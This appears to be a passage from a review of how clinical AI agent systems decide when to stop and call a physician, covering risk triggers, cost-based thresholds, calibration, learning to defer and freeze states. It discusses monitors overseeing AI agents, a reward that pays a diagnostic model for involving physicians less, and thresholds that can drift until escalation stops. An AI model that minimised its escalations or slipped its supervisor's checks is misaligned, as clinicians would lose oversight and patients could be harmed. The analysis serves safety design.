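Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, propose sorting actions into three levels by their risk to the patient. An agent could monitor laboratory values or draft a note without approval. A clinician would have to confirm a proposed medication change or an extra diagnostic test. The clinician would make decisions such as starting drugs that suppress the immune system, or changing a dialysis prescription in a way that could affect blood pressure. They report no test results for this proposal, and they expect the levels to differ between an intensive care unit and a long-term kidney clinic.

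Reversibility matters separately from severity because actions that could cause equally serious harm can leave very different amounts of time to correct them. An agent's draft note can be deleted, but a rapid injection of potassium can stop the heart before anyone reacts. The 71-year-old's antibiotic falls between these because a clinician can still change it if someone tests her blood in time. Booking an INR test for the third day makes the prescription more reversible, so the orchestrator should check the follow-up plan as well as the drug.

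Waiting can do lasting harm too, so a trigger for irreversible harm should also fire when the agents agree to do nothing.

The workflow needs a rule for missing data that doesn't depend on the agents' confidence. Rimac and colleagues don't allow a result to be released automatically if the patient's age or sex is missing, however normal the result looks. For this patient, an equivalent rule would hold the antibiotic if her record has no recent INR, potassium or kidney test. A medication list that omits warfarin is harder to handle, because the software can't tell whether the patient doesn't take it or nobody asked. The orchestrator could require that a clinician or pharmacist has recently confirmed the list.

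### DxDirector's rules and its supervisor

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk trigger for a language model that directs a diagnosis from the patient's first complaint. The model chooses each question or test and asks a physician only for work that software can't do, such as a physical examination. During training, a correct diagnosis earned 10 points divided by the number of these requests, so it earned 5 points after two requests but only 2 after five. This rewards the model for involving physicians less, which is a good reason not to let it decide alone when a case is too dangerous to continue.

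The separate trigger starts from a High-Risk Rule Set, which the researchers drew from the policies of top-level Chinese hospitals and had medical specialists review. It covers five areas:

- unstable vital functions, such as shock or severe breathing trouble
- critical test results, such as high potassium with changes on an ECG
- conditions that need rapid treatment, such as stroke or sepsis
- safety, legal and ethical concerns, such as suicidal plans or signs of abuse
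- actions outside the model's authority, such as starting a prescription

At each step, a ranking model compares the current information with the rules and selects the ten that match best. GPT-4o, acting as supervisor, receives those ten rules along with the patient's complaint, the known facts and the current diagnostic goal. It labels the situation green or red. A red label halts the diagnosis and transfers the case to a physician.

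Selecting only ten rules keeps the supervisor's instructions short, but if the relevant rule ranks eleventh, GPT-4o has to detect the danger without that rule and could fail. Xu and colleagues report results only for the whole process, so their figures don't show how often this happens.

The supervisor isn't fully independent of the model it monitors, either. It reads DxDirector's reasoning at each step, and GPT-4o also helped produce DxDirector's training examples, so the two could share some errors.

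To test the trigger, the researchers took 500 cases from three diagnostic datasets and altered them to include dangers, such as alarming laboratory results or legal concerns. The trigger's red labels were correct 92.47% of the time (precision), and it gave a red label to 98.59% of the dangerous cases (recall). The researchers also tried it on ten real emergency patients, and it flagged all ten.

The supervisor flagged all ten real patients, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A supervisor that missed one in five critically ill patients would still flag ten out of ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). All ten were critically ill, so a trigger that labelled every patient red would have scored just as well.

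### What the precision figure means for a clinic

A precision of 92.47% means that about one stop in 13 was false in the test, where Xu and colleagues had deliberately added dangers to the cases. Most patients in an ordinary clinic don't have a danger that requires an immediate stop, so the share of false stops would probably be higher there.

The false-stop rate depends on the false-positive rate, the share of safe cases that the trigger labels red. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 cases were safe, so nobody can calculate that rate from their results. If half were safe, the published precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 8%.

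Among 10,000 patients, of whom 2% are in danger, the trigger would catch 197 of the 200 dangerous cases if its recall stayed the same. If we assume the 8% figure, it would also stop 784 of the 9,800 safe cases. Only 197 of the 981 stops, or 20%, would be justified, even though the trigger is as good as it was in the test.

Other divisions of the 500 cases fit the published figures equally well and lead to very different clinics.

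| Assumed safe cases among the 500 | Implied false-positive rate | False stops per 10,000 patients | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 196 | 50% |
| 250 | 8% | 784 | 20% |
| 100 | 32% | 3,136 | 6% |

Recall may also change, because a danger that a researcher added to a case may be easier to recognise than one that develops over several notes.

In laboratories, too, many false alarms could lead staff to disregard the valid ones, as *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* warns. The study tested models that detect swapped blood samples. All the swaps were simulated, so its estimates of precision assume that 0.5% of samples are swapped.

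The Chinese laboratory study avoided the problem by drawing its reports at random from routine work. Its revised rules held back 21.5% of the reports that the panel considered fine, and a hospital with similar patients could use that figure to plan staffing. DxDirector's trigger needs a comparable test on consecutive patients, with physicians judging the green cases as well as the red ones.

### When the advice conflicts with a hospital protocol

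*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes rules for choosing the next step based on an AI system's uncertainty. The framework is conceptual and illustrated with one hypothetical patient.

One proposed general rule calls a clinician when the system's uncertainty multiplied by the decision's clinical risk exceeds a limit. This works poorly when agents agree confidently, because low uncertainty can offset high risk. With illustrative numbers, a dangerous decision with a risk of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.02 scores 0.2, while a trivial one with a risk of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.5, so the trivial decision would reach a clinician first. A severe enough risk should stop the workflow however certain the system is.

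A separate rule covers advice that differs from a mandatory hospital protocol. If the risk is above a limit, the system stops automated decisions and refers the conflict to a clinical supervisor, who decides whether to depart from the protocol. If the risk is below the limit, the system withholds its advice and the protocol applies.

There is a reasonable case for suppressing a model's minor objections to a protocol, since the protocol usually has better evidence behind it and clinicians who received every such objection would probably stop reading them. But the rule depends on which risk the system measures, and the framework is ambiguous about this. According to the explanation, the system escalates when following the protocol might endanger the patient, whereas the formula appears to measure the risk of the AI's own advice.

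Suppose the protocol at the 71-year-old's hospital names trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as the first choice for urinary infections, and an agent recommends an antibiotic that barely affects warfarin. The formula would suppress the agent's advice because that advice carries little risk, and she would receive the dangerous drug. A rule that measured the risk of following the protocol would send the conflict to a physician. A hospital that adopts this idea should compare both options and escalate if the protocol's choice looks dangerous for the patient.

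Suppressing warnings can also hide a pattern. If a protocol is out of date, the first sign may be that the system warns against it for dozens of patients with weak kidneys. Each warning might fall below the limit, and no clinician would see how many there were. The hospital can avoid this by logging suppressed warnings and having the people responsible for the protocol review the log regularly. They should also check what happened to those patients, because the model may just be repeating the same mistake.

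### Fixed rules or a model that judges risk?

A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same data, so staff can test it before they use it. Thongprayoon and colleagues want such rules to set limits on agents that no model can override. Their example is a ban on prescribing potassium when a patient's potassium level is above 5.5 mEq/L (5.5 mmol/L).

A fixed rule like that ban can also miss indirect risks. Trimethoprim raises potassium but contains none, so the ban wouldn't stop the 71-year-old's antibiotic even if her potassium were 5.6. Someone has to write another rule for drugs that raise potassium indirectly and keep its drug list complete. Fixed rules can also cause false stops when they lack context. Dialysis patients are expected to have high levels of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, but Çinpolat's laboratory couldn't set a separate critical limit for them.

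A model can cover some of these gaps. It may account for trimethoprim's effect on potassium without a specific rule, and it can detect a brain haemorrhage from the wording of a scan report. But it may also miss a danger in one patient that it caught in another because the notes were worded differently. After a hospital updates the model, earlier test results no longer show how the trigger will behave.

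Fixed rules need testing too. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a check of 833 rules for 30 laboratory tests at a Chinese laboratory company. Staff deleted 51 rules that didn't work as intended. Most of these failures came from human error, such as a letter in the wrong case that prevented a warning from appearing. Six of the 30 tests then needed new or changed rules. For example, the limits for urea were too wide, and the rules for cortisol didn't account for the time of day when staff took the sample.

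As a safeguard, Jin and colleagues' software can release reports for a test automatically only after staff have approved a set number of reports that passed its rules, such as 3,000. If someone has to correct one of those reports because a rule is wrong or missing, the count returns to zero. Since 2019, the system has released more than 3.5 million reports without a clinical complaint, although an error could lead to a complaint only if somebody noticed it.

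A hospital could use the same method for agents that prescribe. If a physician found a dangerous order that the risk rules had allowed, the hospital would suspend automatic ordering for that type of drug until it had corrected and retested the rules.

Someone also has to be responsible for the rules. Rimac and colleagues want a named team to monitor them daily and a laboratory manager to approve them, while Zikos and colleagues assign the task to the hospital's governance board. A board can settle who is accountable, but it probably meets too rarely to correct a faulty warfarin rule on the day a pharmacist finds it. The pharmacist needs the authority to tighten the rule immediately, though loosening it can wait for the board.

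Fixed rules should cover the dangers that clinicians can name in advance, and a model can look for others. The model should be able to add a stop but not cancel one that a fixed rule has triggered. A rule that holds every new trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole order for anyone on warfarin would stop this patient's prescription even if the supervisor and all three agents considered it safe.

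## How is the threshold for calling a physician set?

Fixed rules cover only dangers named in advance. Most orders break no rule, and for those the system can only estimate how likely the order is to be wrong. Someone then has to choose how high that estimate may go before a physician must review the order. A 1% limit would send physicians many safe orders, while a 30% limit would let many dangerous ones through.

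### Weighing an error against a review

Suppose an agent is about to place an order. Let p be the chance that the order is wrong and H the harm if it is. Going ahead then has an expected harm of p × H. A physician may also decide wrongly, with a chance of q, so calling one still leaves an expected harm of q × H. The call also takes up the physician's time, R, and makes the patient wait, which does harm D. The system should call when going ahead would cost more:

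p × H > q × H + R + D

Dividing by H gives the threshold:

p > q + (R + D)/H

Harm, time and delay need a common unit, such as points that a hospital's clinicians agree on. For an afternoon order with a physician nearby, q might be 0.03, H 200 points and R + D 4 points, which gives a threshold of 0.03 + 4/200, or 5%. At night the physician may not answer for hours while an infection goes untreated. If that raises R + D to 24 points, the threshold becomes 0.03 + 24/200, or 15%.

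An order with a 10% chance of being wrong would therefore go to a physician in the afternoon and straight to the pharmacy at night. At night, the review would prevent 14 points of expected harm (0.07 × 200) but cause 24. A hospital that wants these orders reviewed at night should shorten the wait, because lowering the threshold alone would leave patients worse off. It also has to watch the number of calls, since each one can lengthen the wait for everyone else.

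Different actions need different thresholds because H varies so much between them. With q at 0.03 and R + D at 4, an order that could kill the patient (H = 2,000) has a threshold of 3.2%, while a skin cream that might cause a rash (H = 20) has one of 23%. The threshold never falls below q, however large H is, because a review can't help if the physician is as likely to be wrong as the software.

Clinicians will disagree about the harm, H, but the disagreement may matter less than they expect. If one puts H at 100 points and another at 400, their thresholds are 7% and 4%, so both would send an order with a 20% chance of error to a physician.

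The value of q is easier to get wrong because it has to be the physician's error rate on the cases the system escalates, which are probably harder than average. If physicians err on 10% of those cases, the afternoon threshold rises from 5% to 12%.

Research on learning to defer, in which a model either answers a case or passes it to someone else, uses a more general version of this rule. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) assigns each case to the decision-maker with the lowest expected loss plus fee. It also lets the system acquire extra information for a fee, which is worthwhile when the information reduces the expected loss by more than that fee. For the 71-year-old woman on warfarin, a fresh INR that lowered the physician's chance of error from 10% to 3% would reduce the expected loss by 14 points, so it would be worthwhile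 at any fee below 14.

### Does the estimate match how often orders are wrong?

The rule assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the orders with an estimated 5% chance of error are wrong. Tang and Chen (2026) describe in *OmniMed-Jev* how an overconfident model can let errors through with too little scrutiny, while an underconfident one can escalate cases it could have handled.

An overconfident agent can let through orders that a physician should review. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 orders a 4% chance of error, but 12% are wrong. With the 5% threshold, all 1,000 go through, and the 120 errors add up to 24,000 penalty points. If physicians had reviewed the orders, the total would have been 10,000 points, with 6,000 for the 30 errors they would have made and 4,000 for the reviews.

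An agent's estimates can also be correct on average but far too low for one group of patients. Suppose the agent again estimates a 4% chance of error for every order, and this time 40 of the 1,000 are wrong. If 50 of the orders are for patients taking warfarin, the error rate could be 23% for those orders and 3% for the rest. The system would escalate none of the 1,000 orders. The threshold is useful only if the estimates also separate risky orders from safe ones.

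Language models make p particularly hard to estimate. They estimate the probability of the next piece of text, but the threshold requires the probability that a decision is right. A model might write "cystitis", "bladder infection" or "lower urinary tract infection", so its probability for one diagnosis is split among several phrases. Tang and Chen add that the later stages of training, which make a model more useful, also tend to inflate its confidence.

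For these decisions, Tang and Chen's system takes a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each instead of generating text. They compared it with a text-generating model built on the same base and trained on the same images. In three of four types of task, their system reduced reliability error, the mismatch between the probabilities a model states and the rates observed, by a factor of 9 to 126. Accuracy was similar, although the text-generating model was better at counting cells. Each test had only 126 or 200 cases, and Tang and Chen acknowledge that differences in training may explain part of the gain. The approach would suit a question such as "Should this patient receive this drug tonight?", because the possible answers fit on a short list.

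### How much does each extra review gain?

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the system handles fewer cases alone. To draw one, a hospital ranks past orders by their estimated chance of error and removes the riskiest first. At each step, it records the share of orders the system would still handle alone (the coverage) and the error rate among them.

The table uses 1,000 invented orders, of which 50 are wrong. The 50 riskiest orders include 21 of the wrong ones, the next 150 include 15, the next 300 include nine and the safest 500 include five. Each error carries a penalty of 200 points, and physicians make errors on 3% of the orders they review.

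| Orders escalated | Coverage | Error rate among orders kept | Total cost if R + D = 4 | Total cost if R + D = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 95% | 3.1% | 6,300 | 7,300 |
| 200 | 80% | 1.8% | 4,800 | 8,800 |
| 500 | 50% | 1.0% | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 0% | none kept | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Escalating 200 orders costs least when reviews are quick, and escalating 50 costs least when they are slow, which agrees with the thresholds of 5% and 15%. The group of 150 orders has an error rate of 10%, so it is worth reviewing only when reviews are quick. Reviewing all 1,000 orders costs as much as reviewing none, even with a physician nearby, because physicians make mistakes and most of these orders were safe.

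The error rate in the table falls at every step, but that doesn't always happen. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that a stricter threshold reliably maintains or improves accuracy only when there are no "inversion zones", which are ranges of confidence where the system is right more often than it is across all cases with higher confidence. A prescribing agent could have such a zone if it were most confident about patients with short, simple records. Some of those patients may take warfarin that was prescribed by another clinic and is missing from the record. A stricter threshold would then send the well-documented patients to physicians and leave the patients with short records to the agent.

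Doku tested confidence thresholds on film ratings, online shopping and hospital triage records. The thresholds worked well when the uncertainty came from too little data, including in the triage records. They did badly on film ratings when people's tastes had changed. A confidence score based on the number of past ratings then produced as many reversals in accuracy as removing cases at random. Using disagreement among several models or information about how recent the data were worked better, but neither removed the problem. Rating films is very different from prescribing drugs, but hospitals see similar changes when bacteria become resistant or a new drug replaces an old one. An agent could then be confident because it has many past cases, even though those cases are out of date.

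### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead identifies which answers the system can't yet rule out. Suppose a hospital has nine past cases with known diagnoses. For each case, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. The nine scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70.

If a new case resembles these, its score is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking. It has a one in ten chance of being the highest, and so a 90% chance of being no more than 0.70. The system therefore keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30 (1 − 0.70).

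For a new patient, the model assigns probabilities of 0.58 to a bladder infection, 0.34 to a kidney infection and 0.08 to no infection. The prediction set contains both infections, so a system that escalates any set with more than one answer would call a physician. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the set would contain only the bladder infection and the workflow would continue. FRAC-MAS, the system for classifying fractures, used a set with more than one answer as one of its three reasons to escalate.

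The 90% guarantee covers all cases together, but a hospital needs to know how often the system is wrong when it acts without a physician. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have sets with two answers, and each of those sets includes the right one. The other 60 have sets with a single answer, and ten of those answers are wrong. The sets contain the right answer for 90 of the 100 patients, so the guarantee holds. But the system acts alone on the 60 single answers, and one in six of those is wrong. The guarantee could also hold for patients in general and fail for the few who take warfarin.

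The guarantee may also fail when the patient population changes. Doku describes newer methods that adjust to changing data and others that control a chosen quantity, such as the rate of missed diagnoses. These would make the guarantee more relevant to deciding when to stop, but someone must still decide how much harm is acceptable.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on p alone doesn't account for how q varies between cases. Suppose the software has a 20% chance of misreading a blurred scan, and a physician has a 25% chance. For a warfarin order, the software's chance of error is 8% and the physician's is 1%. A 10% threshold on p would escalate only the scan. With H at 200 and R + D at 4, the cost rule escalates a case when p exceeds q by more than 2 percentage points (4/200), so it would escalate only the warfarin order.

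Learning to defer trains a model to make this comparison. Each training case needs the right answer, the software's answer and a physician's answer, so the model can learn when the physician does better.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, decides whether to rely on a predictive model's reading of a medical image or leave the image to clinicians. On a large set of UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual clinical process without raising the rate of missed cancers. CoDoC was tested in hypothetical settings, so the result doesn't show how clinicians would behave if it actually chose their cases. Reading a mammogram is also a narrower task than checking a prescription, which can be wrong in its drug, dose or timing.

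Standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case, but few hospitals could ask 20 physicians to judge thousands of old orders. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40% of the usual number of answers. Their method collects an answer mainly when the remaining candidate rules would lead to different decisions.

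*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a system for deciding whether to defer a case of possible glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and to which expert. The system penalizes missed cases more than false alarms, accounts for differences between experts and limits the share of cases it defers. It also factors in image quality and whether the image is unlike those in training. When no expert is available, however, it keeps the software's answer. A system that places orders needs a safer default for serious risks, because under this rule the 71-year-old's antibiotic would be sent to the pharmacy if nobody was on duty.

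### New populations and small groups

A deferral rule can fail when it moves to a new hospital, because both p and q may change. Zhan tested this by training the image model on one group of patients and leaving it unchanged for two others. Across 899 test images, the deferral system had a lower clinical cost than the image model alone. This is encouraging, but only one of the three groups had diagnoses made directly by ophthalmologists, and Zhan used generated labels where some were missing. The test is therefore better evidence of how the system handles changes in the images than of how a new hospital's doctors would perform.

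Deferral methods can also send physicians a disproportionate share of rare conditions. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three learning-to-defer methods on chest X-rays. Scans showing a collapsed lung made up about 3% of the training data. When the methods deferred roughly 10% of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. Sending more cases of a dangerous condition to a physician may be sensible, but it also changes the mix of cases the physician sees, which may affect how well they judge.

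Pesenti and colleagues tested this effect with 226 members of the public, who sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some people saw equal numbers of each, while others saw 90% of one kind. Participants correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when the set was balanced, but only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. After giving the same answer many times in a row, people were more likely to switch to the other answer wrongly, perhaps because they expected a more even mixture.

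The participants weren't physicians and received no feedback, so the size of the effect may differ in hospitals. Other research that Pesenti and colleagues cite found the opposite in breast cancer screening and airport security, where people tend to miss things they rarely see. Either effect would make q depend on the threshold. A hospital that measures its physicians' accuracy on ordinary orders could then be quite wrong about their accuracy on escalated ones.

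Small groups of patients can also receive worse decisions even when the overall result improves. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* states that its method has no built-in protection for fairness. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a system designed to be fair, which sends skin images either to clinicians or to models that specialise in different groups of patients. When the system handled half the cases without clinicians, about 30% of the images sent to a specialised model went to the one for the other group. This did limited damage because each model still performed adequately on the other group's patients. Even methods designed to be fair should therefore have their results reported separately for each group.

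### HetMedAgent's threshold

HetMedAgent, the system that combined heart ultrasound and ECG findings, shows how far a working threshold can be from the cost rule. It averages three scores and calls a clinician when the average is above 0.5:

U = (confidence term + conflict term + coherence term)/3

The confidence term is 1 minus the highest confidence among the specialist models. The conflict term is their average conflict score. The coherence term is 1 minus the average similarity between consecutive steps in the written reasoning.

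Averaging lets two low scores offset a high one. If the confidence term is 0.2, the coherence term is 0.3 and the conflict score is 0.9, the average is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3, or 0.47, and the system wouldn't call a physician. Even a conflict score of 1, the maximum, would give an average of exactly 0.5, which isn't above the threshold.

Conflict scores were usually much lower than that, averaging 0.279 in the main test with a standard deviation of 0.109. Even with a conflict score two standard deviations above average, about 0.50, the other two terms would have to average slightly more than 0.5 for the system to call a clinician. Conflict could influence borderline cases but could hardly ever cause a stop by itself, which is another reason to let the medication agent freeze a prescription on its own.

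The other two terms also have problems. The confidence term uses only the most confident specialist, so confidences of 0.95 and 0.30 give the same result as 0.95 and 0.95. The coherence term gives repetition a high score. An agent that wrote "the antibiotic is safe" three times would score perfectly, while one that discussed the infection, then the warfarin, then the kidneys might look incoherent.

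Adding an agent also changes what the threshold means. With only one specialist agent, there is no conflict term, so if the other two terms are 0.5 and 0.6, they average 0.55 and the system calls a clinician. If a second specialist joins and the conflict score is a typical 0.28, the average falls to 0.46 and the system no longer calls one, even though the patient is no safer.

### What the test found

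Wang and colleagues tested the threshold on 613 past cases from 514 patients. The system escalated 114 cases (18.6%) when the threshold was fixed at 0.5 and 97 (15.8%) when it changed after each review. The table gives the F1 scores for the changing threshold.

| Prediction | All cases, no escalation | Cases the system kept | Cases it escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 0.844 | 0.890 | 0.543 |
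| Cause | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| Severity | 0.719 | 0.783 | 0.463 |

The cases the system escalated were harder than those it kept, and all three terms in its score helped it find them. With the full score, the average ratio of F1 on kept cases to F1 on escalated cases was 1.679. The ratio fell to 1.389 without the confidence term and to 1.533 without the coherence term, and it was only 1.270 with confidence alone. Although the average has weaknesses as a measure, combining several imperfect signals worked better than relying only on confidence, the most obvious one.

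But a high ratio doesn't prove that the threshold is right. A system could achieve one by escalating only a few cases it would almost certainly get wrong and leaving all its other errors in place. The ratio also treats every error as equally harmful. The cases the system kept still included mistakes, and Wang and colleagues don't estimate how much those mistakes would have harmed patients or compare that harm with the burden of more reviews.

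### A threshold that changes after each review

The changing limit starts at 0.5. It rises by 0.001 when the clinician accepts a recommendation, so the system calls a physician less often, and falls by 0.001 when the clinician modifies one, so the system calls more often.

If clinicians modify a share m of the escalated cases, the average change per review is:

0.001 × (1 − m) − 0.001 × m = 0.001 × (1 − 2m)

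The average change in the limit per review is zero only when clinicians modify half of the recommendations (m = 0.5). If they modify 30%, the limit rises by an average of 0.0004 per review. As it rises, the system escalates only the more doubtful cases, so the modified share should increase until it reaches half. If the share never gets that high, the limit can rise above every score. The system then stops escalating cases, and the limit stays where it is because only reviews can change it.

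Half is a very high share for prescriptions. In the invented set of 1,000 orders, the best policy with quick reviews was to escalate 200, of which 36 were wrong. If physicians changed exactly those 36, they would modify only 18% of what they reviewed, and HetMedAgent's rule would then escalate less. Even among the 50 riskiest orders, only 42% were wrong, so the limit would keep rising and the number of reviews would move towards fewer than 50, even though 200 would be best.

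The harm of an error doesn't affect where the rule settles, so it would settle at the same 50% modification rate for a mild skin cream as for warfarin. A hospital could change this by making the steps unequal. If the limit rises by a after an acceptance and falls by b after a modification, the rule settles where the modification rate m equals a/(a + b). Steps of 0.001 up and 0.009 down would give a rate of 10%. That would be safer for dangerous drugs, but the rule would still control the average among escalated cases, while the cost rule depends on the cases closest to the threshold.

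Unequal steps wouldn't help with errors that no clinician reviews. If an order with a score of 0.47 goes through and the patient bleeds, the limit stays the same, even after hundreds of such errors. Meanwhile, a series of accepted recommendations would keep raising it.

Automation bias would push the limit further in the wrong direction. If physicians overlooked one in five wrong recommendations, they would modify half of the escalated cases only when the recommendations were wrong in 62.5% of them (0.5/0.8). The system would therefore have to become even more selective before the limit stopped rising. Conversely, if the software counts every small edit as a modification, a physician who only rewords the instructions could cause more calls.

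The experiment couldn't show any of this because no clinicians took part. Wang and colleagues used the recorded correct answers as feedback, equivalent to a reviewer who never makes a mistake. The limit also couldn't have moved by more than 0.097 in 97 reviews with steps of 0.001, so the test was probably too short to show where it would settle.

Wang and colleagues list the simulated feedback and the lack of weighting for clinical severity among their limitations. They suggest multiplying the threshold by a severity factor, combining feedback from several clinicians and limiting how far the threshold can move. These changes would help, but the system would still need information about the cases it doesn't escalate.

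### Setting a threshold in a hospital

A hospital could start by sorting actions into a few groups with similar harms and delays, such as new drugs that interact with warfarin, other new antibiotics and repeat prescriptions. Physicians, pharmacists and patients can then agree on rough values for H, R and D in each group. They should also try higher and lower values, because a threshold that changes little across those values is safer to adopt than one that depends on a single guess.

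The next step is a silent deployment, in which the agents make recommendations that clinicians don't see, and clinicians make decisions as usual. An independent panel can later judge both the decisions and the recommendations, which gives the hospital an estimate of p and a first estimate of q. The hospital can then calculate the total cost at several thresholds, as in the table of 1,000 orders.

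Silent running can reveal serious failures. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted blocked urine flow from infants' kidneys. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing, so a threshold chosen from the earlier results would have been useless from the first day. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

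A silent trial also lets a hospital adjust settings before they affect anyone. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that one service used its silent period to choose the system's configuration and prepare its safety documents. For models that help choose heart rhythm drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking calibration, missing data, response time and how often patients fall outside the group the model was built for. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials vary widely and that no formal guidance exists for them, so each hospital has to decide how long to run one. The length should depend on how many errors the hospital has seen in each group of actions, since a month may contain almost none.

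Silent running can't measure how physicians will behave once the system chooses their cases, so the hospital has to measure q again after launch, on escalated orders and with judges who didn't make the original decisions.

The hospital also needs to review a random sample of the orders that the system didn't escalate. Otherwise, it learns that the system should have stopped only when somebody notices the harm. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tests statistical ways to estimate a model's errors at a new hospital with a different patient population, when only some patients' outcomes are known. In one experiment, the researchers had to simulate the outcomes to compare the estimates with the truth. A random audit is slower, but it checks unescalated orders directly and depends on fewer assumptions.

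The sample has to be large enough to show that errors are rare. If reviewers find no errors in 100 unescalated orders, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would pass such an audit roughly one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰). If they find none in 300 orders, the true rate could still be about 1% by the same calculation.

Small groups need extra sampling. If 5% of patients take warfarin, a random audit of 400 orders would include only about 20 orders for those patients, and finding no errors in those 20 would still be compatible with an error rate of 14%. The hospital could audit half of the orders for patients on warfarin and one in 20 of the others. When it calculates the overall error rate, it should count each audited order from the warfarin group as two orders and each of the others as 20.

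The hospital should compare patient groups on both the share of orders escalated and the error rate among orders that were not. If one group has more errors to begin with, equal escalation rates can still leave it at greater risk. HetMedAgent's subgroup analysis found few significant differences in accuracy by age or sex, but only 47 cases involved patients aged 85 or over. At the overall escalation rate of 15.8%, only about seven of those cases would have reached a clinician, too few to judge a threshold for elderly patients.

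The hospital should repeat these checks on a schedule and whenever it changes a model, adds an agent, adopts a new drug protocol or begins treating a different population. It should also recalculate the threshold when the wait for a physician changes, even if the software stays the same, because the threshold depends on D. For example, if the night team starts answering in ten minutes, keeping the 15% threshold would let through orders that a physician now has time to check.

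## What exactly is frozen, and how does work resume?

When a score crosses the threshold, the orchestrator needs a more precise instruction for handling the order than "stop." That instruction doesn't specify whether the patient's other orders continue, whether a physician who opens the case counts as approving it, or what to do about tablets that left the pharmacy an hour ago. A hospital can settle these questions in advance by defining the freeze as a set of states, with rules for moving between them.

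### The states of an order

An automated order should be in exactly one state at a time.

| State | What it means | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Agents may prepare the order and send it if it passes every check | Sent, or frozen |
| Frozen | The order can't leave the system, and no clinician has accepted the case | Under review, or timed out |
| Under review | A named clinician has accepted the case | Released, modified, cancelled or timed out |
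| Timed out | The clinician didn't accept the case or decide in time | Under review by a second clinician |
| Released | A clinician has approved this exact order | Sent, or frozen again if the facts have changed |
| Modified | A clinician has changed the order | Running, as a new order that must pass the checks |
| Cancelled | A clinician has decided against the order | Nothing further |

Under these rules, a frozen order can reach the pharmacy only through a clinician's decision. It stays frozen even if the agents later agree with each other or a deadline passes without an answer.

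Accepting a case does not release the order, because a physician may accept the case and then be called to an emergency before reviewing it. If acceptance released the order, the patient would receive a drug that nobody had considered. The deadline also has to keep running during the review, or the order could wait all night for a physician who is busy elsewhere.

A modified order goes through the checks again because physicians make mistakes too. A physician who replaces one antibiotic with another may overlook an allergy, and the mistake is easiest to correct while the case is still open.

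The freeze should restrict only the software, and physicians must still be able to prescribe by hand at any time. But if one physician orders a new antibiotic by hand and another later releases the frozen antibiotic order, the patient could receive both. The system should therefore alert whoever is reviewing a frozen order when a physician enters a manual order for the same problem.

### How much to freeze

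The narrowest freeze stops only one action. For the 71-year-old woman on warfarin, that would be the order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Everything else continues, including an automatic message telling her to collect the drug, so she might go to the pharmacy for a prescription that isn't there.

A wider freeze also covers everything that depends on the action, so the message should wait with the order. An INR test that an agent has booked for the third day should probably go ahead, because she takes warfarin whichever antibiotic she receives. The orchestrator can't determine this from the sequence of the agents' actions alone, so it needs a list of which actions depend on the order.

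Such a list can still miss a clinical connection. Her warfarin refill is a separate order from a separate agent and doesn't depend on the antibiotic in the software, even though the two drugs interact. Freezing the refill as well could leave her without warfarin and at risk of a clot. It would be safer to let the refill continue and show it to the physician who reviews the antibiotic.

The hospital can also freeze all automated actions for one patient. This makes sense when the whole record is in doubt, for instance if a blood sample in it may have come from someone else. The freeze needs exceptions for tests and monitoring, or it would block the repeat blood sample that could resolve the doubt.

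The widest freeze stops the whole service. Hospitals are now planning kill switches of this kind for their AI tools. A full stop is appropriate when the fault is in the software, such as when a medication agent loses access to its drug-interaction database. If the service handles 40 orders an hour, a six-hour freeze would leave 240 waiting, and releasing them all at once would mean acting on information up to six hours old. Staff should therefore restart the most urgent orders first and have the system check each one against current data.

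A freeze should cover as much as the fault could affect. Until the cause is known, the hospital could freeze hard-to-reverse actions widely and let tests, draft notes and appointments continue.

### What DxDirector does after a red label

DxDirector, the model that directs a diagnosis under a separate supervisor, has a freeze that covers one patient's diagnosis. Xu and colleagues describe four steps that follow when the supervisor labels a situation red:

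1. The model stops planning. It may still summarise the case, but it no longer orders tests or recommends how to interpret them.
2. The system sends the clinician a card with the patient's complaint, the latest facts, and the risk rules and limits that the case matched.
3. All rights over the diagnosis pass to the clinician, and the system waits for an explicit acknowledgement before the model does anything else.
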